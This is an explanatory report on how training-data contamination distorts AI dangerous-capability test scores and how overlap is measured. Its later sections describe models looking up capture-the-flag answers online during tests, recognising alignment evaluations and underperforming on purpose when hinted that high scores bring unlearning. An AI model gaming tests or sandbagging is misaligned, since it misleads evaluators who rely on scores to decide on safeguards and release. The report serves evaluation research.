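# What AI evaluators need to know about training data to interpret capability tests

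## Why does a test result depend on what the model was trained on?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could cause severe harm or give someone serious help in causing it. These tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) working outside human control. Developers and outside testers run them before a model's release, and most produce a score, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly or tasks it completed. What that score means depends partly on the training data, the material the model learned from.

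Suppose two models each solve 60 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test. The first model's training data included web pages with worked solutions to most of those tasks, and the second model's did not. The second model had to work out its answers, so it could probably break into other software with similar flaws. The first may have the same skill, or it may mostly be recalling the solutions. An evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key. They add that testing AI is harder in one respect, because the examiner cannot inspect what the system saw in training.

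### What the tests are used for

Developers test their own models, and many also bring in external evaluators. METR, for example, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Apollo Research looks for deception and deliberate underperformance, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures hacking skill among other things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators can often send a model questions and read its answers but not look inside it, that they receive little technical information, and that they tend to get days rather than weeks for testing.

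SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about virology research and laboratory work. That score excludes questions the model refused to answer. The baseline for human experts is 21.6%. The model did about as well on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts are a less likely explanation for the score. But the results don't show how much of the 61% the model recalled from its training data and how much it reasoned out.

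The answer matters because developers use test scores to make decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, groups its main biology tests by whether they inform a rating of "High" or "Critical" capability. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Test results can also lead a developer to add safeguards, such as filters that block hazardous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that several developers did so in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

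Other decisions concern when to release a model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic was holding back its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. In the GPT-6.2 case, the finding that led to a change concerned the model's willingness to help rather than its skill. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all such requests.

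### What goes into a model at each stage

The composition of training data includes its sources, subjects and languages, the proportions among them, the share written by machines, and what the developer removed. Most leading developers publish little of this information, but the group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that built K2-Horizon, a family of six models, released most of the pretraining data along with the models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) lets readers follow one model through all its stages of training.

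Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and picks up most of its knowledge this way. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team developed its final mix from an earlier one with 36.8% web text, 25% source code and reasoning about code, 12.7% mathematics, 16.4% machine-written documents that demonstrate things like planning or weighing evidence, and small shares of instruction-style data and languages other than English. These categories are too coarse for someone testing dangerous capabilities, because "web text" could include any number of virology papers and write-ups of software exploits.

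Pretraining also largely determines the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, although later training can add newer material. Pretraining is the obvious stage for data filtering, in which a developer removes selected material, such as hazardous biology text, before training begins.

The mix of training data affects test scores even when it contains no leaked test items. Before settling on its recipe, the K2 Team trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on each of several candidate mixes and ran the models on 13 standard tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge. The model trained with extra instruction-style data averaged 40.5, and the one with extra web text averaged 36.6. The team then used smaller runs to predict scores at about 31 billion parameters, where the predicted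 order reversed, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the other. None of the 13 tests covered dangerous skills, but a gap of about four points between models of the same size is a reason not to treat a score as a property of the model's design alone.

Post-training, in the broad sense, is all the training after pre-training. For K2-Horizon, it began with a bridging step that the team calls mid-training, which used another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. Post-training usually includes two further methods, whose order varies between developers.

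In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses, such as records of successful software repairs or answers written by chemists. Composition here means which subjects the examples cover, how many there are, and who or what produced them. This stage uses less data than pretraining, but the amount is no longer trivial. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning data.

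In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The K2 Team used this method to train separate specialist versions of its largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance, then merged them into one model. The data at this stage is mostly tasks, practice environments and scoring rules, so a list of training documents would not show it. This matters particularly for hacking tests, because a developer that trains a model on thousands of practice break-ins may raise its score a lot even if no test item appears in training, and the resulting skill may be real.

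Synthetic data, which is text written by an AI model, can enter training at any stage. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus are synthetic. In one part of the pipeline, the team took about 6 million questions, retrieved eight relevant documents for each, and had an open model from OpenAI use them to write 1.1 billion new documents, in genres from lesson plans to legal memoranda. A description of such data's composition has to identify both the model that wrote it and the source material, because facts from a source document can enter training in entirely different words.

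### Who chooses the data and who writes the tests

Machine-learning researchers used to have a simple protection against leaked answers. A test's designer usually specified which examples were for training and which were for testing, and everyone who entered a system used the same split. A designer with 10,000 labeled questions might publish 9,000 for training and score every system on the other 1,000. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe how web-scale training ended this arrangement. Developers now choose their own training data and often keep it secret, while other people write the tests and often publish them. Test writers therefore can't check the training data for their questions, and the developers who could check have no duty to report what they find. Zhang and colleagues examined the practices of 30 developers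 and found that 9 had published enough information for others to judge the overlap.

Train-test overlap is the extent to which test data appears in the training data. It can arise without anyone intending it. A test writer may post the questions on a public website, where a developer's web crawler collects them. The questions may also draw on public material, such as Wikipedia, that is already in the training data. An evaluator who runs a test through a developer's online service sends the questions to that developer, which may store them and train a later model on them. The K2 Team adds that overlap can come from synthetic data built from test problems and from public training datasets that include test portions.

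Contamination is narrower than overlap: it is exposure in training to test items, their answers or close variants that can make a score misstate the skill being tested. A developer can measure overlap by searching the training data, but whether the overlap distorts a score depends on what the score is supposed to show. If the claim is only that a model knows a published fact, having trained on that fact does not distort the score. Angulo and colleagues similarly say that prior access becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score through something other than the claimed capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include answers that an agent finds during the test, for instance by browsing the web. This can inflate a score just as badly, but the fault is in how the test was run, so an evaluator could not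 detect it from knowledge of the training data.

Zhang and colleagues give an example involving the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer problems could be harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop from all to none. It is more likely that the model had memorized the older problems.

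A test writer can respond by using only new problems, or by building a held-out test, whose items stay private so that nobody can train on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for dozens of models, uses private items for this reason. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping items private prevents only the most direct kind of leak. A private question about a genetic disease may be based on a published case report that the model was trained on. A question that asks for a prediction may concern an event that has since happened. A new puzzle can follow such a familiar template that the model solves it without the intended reasoning.

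Some test writers therefore keep the underlying facts private as well. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts the outcomes of laboratory experiments. It uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. When new, such a test is about as free of training-data contamination as it can be, but 21 results are too few to support fine distinctions between models.

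### Danger overstated and danger missed

Charnock and colleagues call it a false positive when an evaluator overestimates a model's dangerous capabilities. This error can delay a useful model or lead to restrictions that biologists and security staff have to work around. If a test instead misses a dangerous capability, which is a false negative, a dangerous model can be released to the public, and the developer cannot take it back if anyone can download its weights. Information about training data helps evaluators avoid both errors in three ways.

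The most familiar use of information about training data is to judge contamination, meaning whether the model saw the test during training. This mainly guards against false positives. Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a study by Lee, Bae and Yun in which AI agents scored 14.4% on a reused public collection of such exercises and 6.3% on live competition challenges. Live challenges may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues cite stronger evidence from the research group Transluce, which found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced answers to exercises that were broken. Memory is the likely explanation when there is no working route to the flag. An evaluator who knew which exercises were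 in the training data could exclude those solves before reporting how dangerous the model is.

Checking whether a developer really removed hazardous data mostly helps evaluators catch false negatives. Suppose a developer says it filtered out dangerous virology, and the model then does badly on a virology test. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, because the evaluator prompted it poorly, or because it underperforms on purpose, which OpenAI lists among the known hazards of testing. An evaluator who takes the low score as confirmation of the developer's claim may stop testing too early. If the filter let a good deal of material through, a more persistent user may still be able to draw out the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could give evaluators estimates of how much dual-use material (useful for both research and harm) got past the filters, and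 that these details would help evaluators anticipate what a model has learned and target their tests.

Evaluators can also use knowledge of the training data to separate recall from general skill, and they can err in either direction. An evaluator who mistakes recall for skill will expect the model to handle new pathogens or unfamiliar networks that it can't, which is a false positive. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a high score as memorization. Doing so is often reasonable for a hacking test, because a memorized flag is useful only in the exercise it came from, but it can be a serious error in biology. A model that has memorized a working laboratory protocol can give it to someone who lacks it, and that person gets the same help whether or not the model could have worked the protocol out.

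## How does seeing test material in training change a score?

Seeing test material in training raises a score when the model correctly answers items it would otherwise have got wrong. The increase depends on how many test items the model saw, how often, when in training and in what form.

### How test material gets into training data

The most obvious way for test material to enter training data is through copies of the test files. A developer can exclude the official copy, but other copies usually exist. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how new tests quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets that reuse parts of older ones. Even when access to the official copy is restricted, test items can still arrive inside a larger collection that a developer downloads, or through distillation,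 in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another that may have been trained on the test.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the common ways that test problems reach training data. A write-up can give the model both the answer and the method, even if it doesn't quote the question.

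Angulo and colleagues group paraphrases and translations of test items with verbatim copies, because keeping the test private would have prevented all of them. They cite Yang and colleagues, who found that a model with only 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test items. A search for matching strings of words can miss reworded items.

Even a private test may draw on public material, so *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that test designers search common training corpora for that material as well as for their questions. A model can also score higher by memorizing part of an answer or closely related information.

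Test material can also enter during post-training. Fine-tuning datasets often pair questions with good answers, as many tests do, and Reddy and Karmakar note that some of these datasets include test-like questions. Some practitioners add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank.

Test questions can enter training data through prompts logged while an earlier model took the test, as Zhang and colleagues describe. This route matters most to evaluators with private tests, because the log contains the questions even if nobody published them. If an agent succeeded at a task, the record of its actions also contains a working solution.

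An agent can also find answers while the test is running. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent tests for such cases. One test was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, many of which have write-ups online. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a write-up or flag on the web in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. It found no such instances for the other models it checked. In one of the GPT-5 instances, the model downloaded a write-up, searched it for the letters that mark a flag, and submitted the match.

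Training-data records would not reveal such lookups, which can happen even on a test written after training ended. The evidence is in each run's log, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to report it for each run rather than once for the whole test.

### How exposure enters the score

Let f be the fraction of test items that the model saw in training, p_seen its accuracy on those items, and p_unseen its accuracy on the rest. The overall score S is then:

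S = f × p_seen + (1 − f) × p_unseen

Suppose 30% of a test's items were in a model's training data, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 50% of the others. Its overall score is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 50% = 62%. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind needs the 50% figure, but sees only the 62%.

To recover the accuracy on unseen items, the evaluator has to run the formula backwards:

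p_unseen = (S − f × p_seen) / (1 − f)

This requires a value for f, which an outsider usually doesn't have. If f could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and accuracy on seen items is still 0.90, the same score of 0.62 fits a wide range of skill:

| Share of items seen (f) | Accuracy on unseen items (p_unseen) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 |

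Now suppose a developer treats any model that scores above 0.60 as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model that scores 0.62 is over that threshold, but if f exceeds 1/15, or about 7%, its accuracy on unseen items is below 0.60. So if the model saw one test item in ten, it crossed the threshold because of the exposure, and the result is a false alarm.

A longer test would not narrow the range in the table, because that range comes from not knowing f. It would only reduce the variation due to chance, which with 100 items could move a score of 0.62 by about 10 points either way.

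An evaluator who knows f also has to estimate how much the exposure helped. If the model saw 30% of the items but gets only 70% of those right, its accuracy on the rest is about 0.59 instead of 0.50. If the exposure had no effect, the score of 0.62 needs no correction.

The model's skill on the whole test may also differ from p_unseen, because the seen questions may be harder or easier than the rest. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of 500 questions in which the model had seen 30%. When the seen questions were the hard ones, dropping them left an easier test, so the corrected score was still wrong. When they were the easy ones, exposure changed little, because the model would mostly have answered them correctly anyway. They propose that developers deliberately insert some test questions into the training data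 at known rates and use them to calibrate an estimate of what the model has memorized, which an outside evaluator cannot do alone.

### Experiments that plant test items in training data

Researchers who control the training data can measure the gap between p_seen and p_unseen directly. They add some test items to the data, leave out comparable ones, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups.

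Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this with questions from seven public tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They kept 10,000 questions out of training entirely and inserted others at random points, between 4 and 144 times each. In one set of runs the amount of training data grew with the size of the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule for balancing the two. The accuracies, in percent, were:

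| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

Training on four copies of the test questions added 16 points to the largest model's accuracy on those questions. With 144 copies, every model, large or small, came close to a perfect score.

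Other runs separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. With training data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, 12 copies added 18 points when training used twice the Chinchilla amount of data, and had no detectable effect at 15 times. Developers now routinely train well beyond the Chinchilla amount, and the open model OLMo-7B used 17.5 times as much.

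The effect of seeing test items shrinks with further training because models forget. In one run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the test items early, then trained the model on new text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of this further training, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave no advantage. Some of the advantage remained when they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, so the later text had to be new for the advantage to disappear.

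They also continued training OLMo-7B from a partly trained version. Inserting four copies of each of four tests raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two of the tests no longer showed a significant effect, and scores on the other two were still inflated by about 2 points.

Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each training step, helps explain the forgetting. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier training by (1 − γλ). Over enough steps, the direct contribution of any one batch of data approaches zero. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, models forgot test items faster than this calculation alone would imply. They also applied the calculation to larger training runs and estimated that Llama 3 405B, a model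 from Meta, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. That estimate is a heuristic, since retraining a model of that size to check it was far beyond their budget.

Later work supports the main findings. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies inflated accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies inflated it by 19. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training data contained inserted text, including test items, at up to 256 copies each. Models memorized text repeated a given number of times less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on how frequent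 an item is relative to the rest of the training data, so a raw count of copies can be misleading.

The timing of exposure also matters. Both groups found that models tend to forget material that they see early in training and never again. But Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training, even compared with questions concentrated near the end. A popular test that many websites copy over several years could plausibly appear in training data this way.

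Most of the tests in these experiments let the model choose among answers or sentence endings, but many dangerous-capability tests require it to produce a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

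The models had memorized the solutions and learned little else. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero. Long solutions were harder for the models to reproduce than short ones, and adding more randomness to the choice of each token cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. The models were very small and could not solve the problems without help, so the results don't show how exposure combines with real mathematical ability.

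A score advantage that fades during pretraining can return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four open models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped and then fell, and by the end the exposed and clean versions performed about the same. They then post-trained the models on data that contained no test items, and a gap of more than 2 points opened in nearly every case, reaching 4 points for the smallest model.

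After reinforcement learning, part of that gap was real skill, since the exposed models also did somewhat better on related tests they had not seen, perhaps because the leaked items were good practice problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the exposed models did better only on the leaked tests. The gaps are small, and the error bars don't allow for variation between training runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The finding still matters because evaluators normally run dangerous-capability tests on post-trained models, and a check that finds no inflation in the pretrained model could miss an effect that appears only after post-training.

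Exposure to test material during post-training can have a large effect on scores with very little data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples. The other was trained on about 13,700, made up of 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six mathematics and science tests. The clean version averaged 42.5 across the six tests, and the other averaged 53.3. Clean training reached a higher average, 61.2, but with 1.2 million examples.

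None of these experiments is close to the scale of a current frontier model. The largest used 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, while the largest K2-Horizon model used 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. More data dilutes a handful of copies, but larger models memorize more easily, and nobody has measured the net effect at that scale. A few stray copies early in pretraining are probably harmless. Hundreds of copies spread through the corpus, or any copies in post-training, are a better reason to distrust a score, because little or no later training follows to reduce their effect.

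### Hacking challenges and hazardous-knowledge questions

Public hacking challenges are unusually prone to contamination because competitors customarily publish write-ups of their solutions, often including the flag. The write-ups that GPT-5 found during CAISI's tests were on the open web, where crawlers could also collect them as training data.

A model that has memorized the flag can pass a hacking test without attacking anything. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had difficulty reproducing long solutions, but a flag is short, so that difficulty may not protect the test. Bordt and colleagues also warn that random or otherwise unique strings may not fade in the way that ordinary test questions do. A model that has memorized the method instead still has to carry out the attack, and it may be able to reuse the technique on other software.

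CAISI found that every model it examined on Cybench sometimes tried to guess a flag from the wording of the challenge, and that none of the guesses was correct. This suggests that a model is unlikely to guess a correct flag by luck. It is also mild evidence against widespread memorization of Cybench flags, since a model that remembered a flag could have submitted it. But CAISI's search covered older models and may have missed cases.

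Chance is therefore a poor explanation for Claude 3.5's answers to the broken exercises in Transluce's study. Zhang and colleagues attribute those answers to memory. Another case shows how an evaluator can distinguish memory from a leak in the test itself. *Introducing Docent*, Transluce's account of its tool for analyzing agent logs, describes a challenge in which Claude was supposed to attack a blogging service. Claude instead found the flag in a configuration file that the test's designers had left in view. When the researchers removed the flag from that file, Claude could no longer solve the challenge. If Claude had memorized the flag or been able to carry out the intended attack, it should still have succeeded.

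GPT-4's record on Codeforces programming problems shows how much p_seen and p_unseen can differ. In the check described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues trace to a post on Twitter, p_seen was 1 and p_unseen was 0. The formula then reduces to S = f, so a score on a mixture of old and new problems would measure only the share of old ones. In a broader comparison, GPT-4's success rate fell steeply for problems published after September 2021, at every level of difficulty and for every type of problem, so harder recent problems cannot explain the drop.

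Sets of questions about hazardous knowledge are exposed in a similar way. Some are public, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a collection of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is hard to find measurements of how much of these sets has reached training data, so the best evidence comes from a general test. Reddy and Karmakar took 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and searched the web for each. They flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall, and three of the nine on computer security.

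Nine questions are too few for a reliable rate, and a question on the web may not be in any model's training data. But the search would have missed reworded copies. If a third of a hazardous-knowledge test were in the training data, and exposure had the effect assumed in the worked example, it would raise the score by about 13 points. The higher score would overstate the model's knowledge only if the model had memorized which option is correct rather than learned the hazardous fact behind it.

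### When a model recognizes the test

Training text can affect a test result even if it contains none of the test's questions or answers. Researchers publish papers about their tests, and developers publish reports that describe test scenarios and quote earlier models' responses. A model trained on this text may identify a similar scenario as a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

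This can push a score in either direction. A model that underperforms on purpose scores below its actual skill, while one that works out what the grader wants may score above it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an OpenAI model that reasoned the scoring might reward it for declining a task because it lacked clearance. A grader would see caution, though the model may only have been guessing how it would be scored.

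Much of the evidence comes from alignment tests, which test for honesty and safe behavior. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* (2025) reports that the model almost always answered correctly when shown the transcript of such a test and asked what the test was for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, mentioned being tested more readily than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes Apollo's finding that the model's reasoning referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1.

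Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 in its tests, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. But in at least some cases, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, so Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion explained part of the result. Apollo also found that the model strategically underperformed when there were hints in the context that a high score would lead to unlearning, which is training to remove a skill. In a dangerous-capability test, this behavior would produce a false negative.

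Models may differ more in how often they mention a test than in how well they can identify one. In the same document, the UK AI Security Institute reports that Sonnet 4.5 commented unprompted on being tested 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When the institute directly asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. An evaluator who counts only unprompted comments could therefore underestimate how often a model has recognized the test.

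The evidence is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reviewed a small sample of transcripts from its own such tests and found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 had recognized them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Recognizing a test also does not always change a model's answers. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores could lead to unlearning or block its release. In 52% of samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognizing an alignment test, but it still answered correctly.

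Newer models may be harder to judge. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR warned that further training could make models better at evading monitoring instead of better behaved. According to METR, testers cannot rule this out before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Several of these findings point to post-training as a cause, so they don't isolate the effect of published text about tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of tests during post-training. In the reinforcement learning run that Hobbhahn described, signs of recognition rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in the run. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5 had made the same kind of comment during training, mostly in practice environments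 built around high-stakes alignment dilemmas. A model that has worked through many such environments may recognize a new one without having read about the test. Searching the pretraining text for the test's name would not reveal this, so an evaluator would also need a description of the practice environments.

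## How is overlap measured when the training data can be searched?

Usually only the developer can search the training data directly for test material, but outsiders can too when the developer has published the data. Most published figures on train-test overlap come from searches for identical stretches of text.

### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram search cuts each test item into overlapping runs of a fixed length and checks whether any of them appear in the training data. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which documents an open pretraining dataset, describes a search that uses 13-word runs. The dataset's builders first normalized the text by converting it to lowercase and removing common words such as "the". They then cut the test items into 13-word runs, removed exam instructions and other boilerplate, and stored the remaining runs in an index.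 They then scanned the training data for anything in the index. Other teams index the training data instead and look up each run from the test, which makes the same comparison.

Take an invented test question: "A baker sells 12 loaves every morning and 7 every afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in five days?" Without capitals and punctuation, it is 20 words long. The first 13-word run goes from "a" to "many", the second from "baker" to "loaves", and so on, which makes eight runs. There are 16 runs of five words. Here is what a search would find for four different texts in the training data:

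| Text in the training data | 13-word runs found (of 8) | 5-word runs found (of 16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | 8 | 16 |
| Copy with "7" changed to "8" | 0 | 11 |
| Second sentence only | 0 | 5 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 |

The 13-word search misses the altered copy because the changed number is near the middle of the question, so all eight runs include it. The paraphrase is "Each day a bakery sells a dozen loaves before noon and seven after it. What are its total sales over five days?" It is the same problem with the same answer, 95, but the longest run it shares with the test question is "five days". A search for two-word runs would find it, along with a huge amount of unrelated text.

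The last step is to decide how much matching text makes an item count as overlapping. The strictest rule flags an item after a single match. Others use the share of the item that matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, cuts each item into 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and computes:

η = (strings found in the training data) / (strings in the item)

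An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. With these cut-offs and five-word runs, the baker question would be suspicious if a training text contained only its second sentence, because η would be 5/16, or 31%.

### The methods behind GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1

Many later searches copied the 13-word rule from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI tried to remove overlapping text before training by deleting each matching 13-word run and a 200-character window around it. A bug left some overlap in place, especially in long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

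OpenAI therefore measured the overlap that remained. For most tests it used runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on how long the test's items were, and flagged an item if any run matched the training data. It flagged more than half the items on a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed when it left out the flagged items. OpenAI put an asterisk on its results for PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, and Winograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. It also dropped several tests whose text was almost entirely in the training data.

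In 2023, OpenAI measured overlap for GPT-4 by comparing characters rather than words, as Zhang and colleagues note. It removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character strings from each test item, and flagged the item if any string appeared in the training data. It then rescored the model without the flagged items and concluded that overlap had little effect on most results. For professional and academic exams, it reported the lower of the two scores. Sampling three strings reduces the computation needed for the search, but it can miss an item when only part of it is in the training data.

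Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.1 used runs of eight tokens and measured the share of each item's tokens that fell inside a matching run. Instead of one fixed threshold, Meta chose a threshold for each test, picking the one at which overlap appeared to help the model most. It then estimated the performance gain, which is the score on the whole test minus the score on the clean items. If S is the overall score, f the share of items flagged, and p_flagged and p_clean the accuracy on each group, then:

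gain = S − p_clean = f × (p_flagged − p_clean)

The model in the earlier example scored 62% overall but 50% on unseen items, so the gain would be 12 points if the search flagged exactly the items it had seen. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, Meta flagged 85% of items and estimated a gain of about 14 points for its largest model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it flagged 52% of items but estimated a gain of only about 1 point. The share of items flagged is therefore a poor guide to how much the overlap raised the score.

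### When flagged items are also easier

The gain estimate assumes that flagged and clean items are equally hard, which is often false. GPT-3 answered 89.9% of the flagged PIQA questions correctly and 79.3% of the clean ones. Memorization could explain the difference, but OpenAI saw a similar one in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorize. OpenAI suspected that the flagged questions were easier, because their writers had copied from web pages, but could not prove this. Checking against a smaller model is useful but not decisive, because experiments by Bordt and colleagues showed that small models can memorize too.

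The word puzzles in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* are a clearer case. On one set of anagrams, GPT-3 solved 49.8% of the flagged items and 13.8% of the rest. The flagged word puzzles that OpenAI inspected were mostly palindromes and trivial unscramblings, such as "kayak = kayak", which are easy whether or not the model has seen them before.

The clean group can also be too small to be informative. On QuAC, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a text, only 38 of 7,353 items were clean, and GPT-3 did about 10 points better on those than on the whole test. On DROP, another reading test, the search flagged more than 90% of items, and GPT-3 did 7 points worse on the rest. But the matching documents contained only the passages, not the questions or answers. The test supplies the passage anyway, so training on it should help little. A match with source material would matter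 more in a test of hazardous knowledge that supplies no passage, because the source may contain the answer.

### Matching by meaning

To catch paraphrases, a search has to compare what texts mean. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to search the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for text close in meaning to benchmark items. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data used to turn the base model into its instruction-following version. Embedding this text, about 260 gigabytes, took two days on eight high-end AI chips. Two texts can be close in meaning without posing the same problem, so the researchers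 then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge the closest matches. It counted a pair as a duplicate if the training text posed the same task as the test item or a harder task that included it.

They did this for two coding tests, and found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from Codeforces. They then ran several published filters on the confirmed duplicates to see how many each would have removed:

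| Filter | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3's 13-word rule | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

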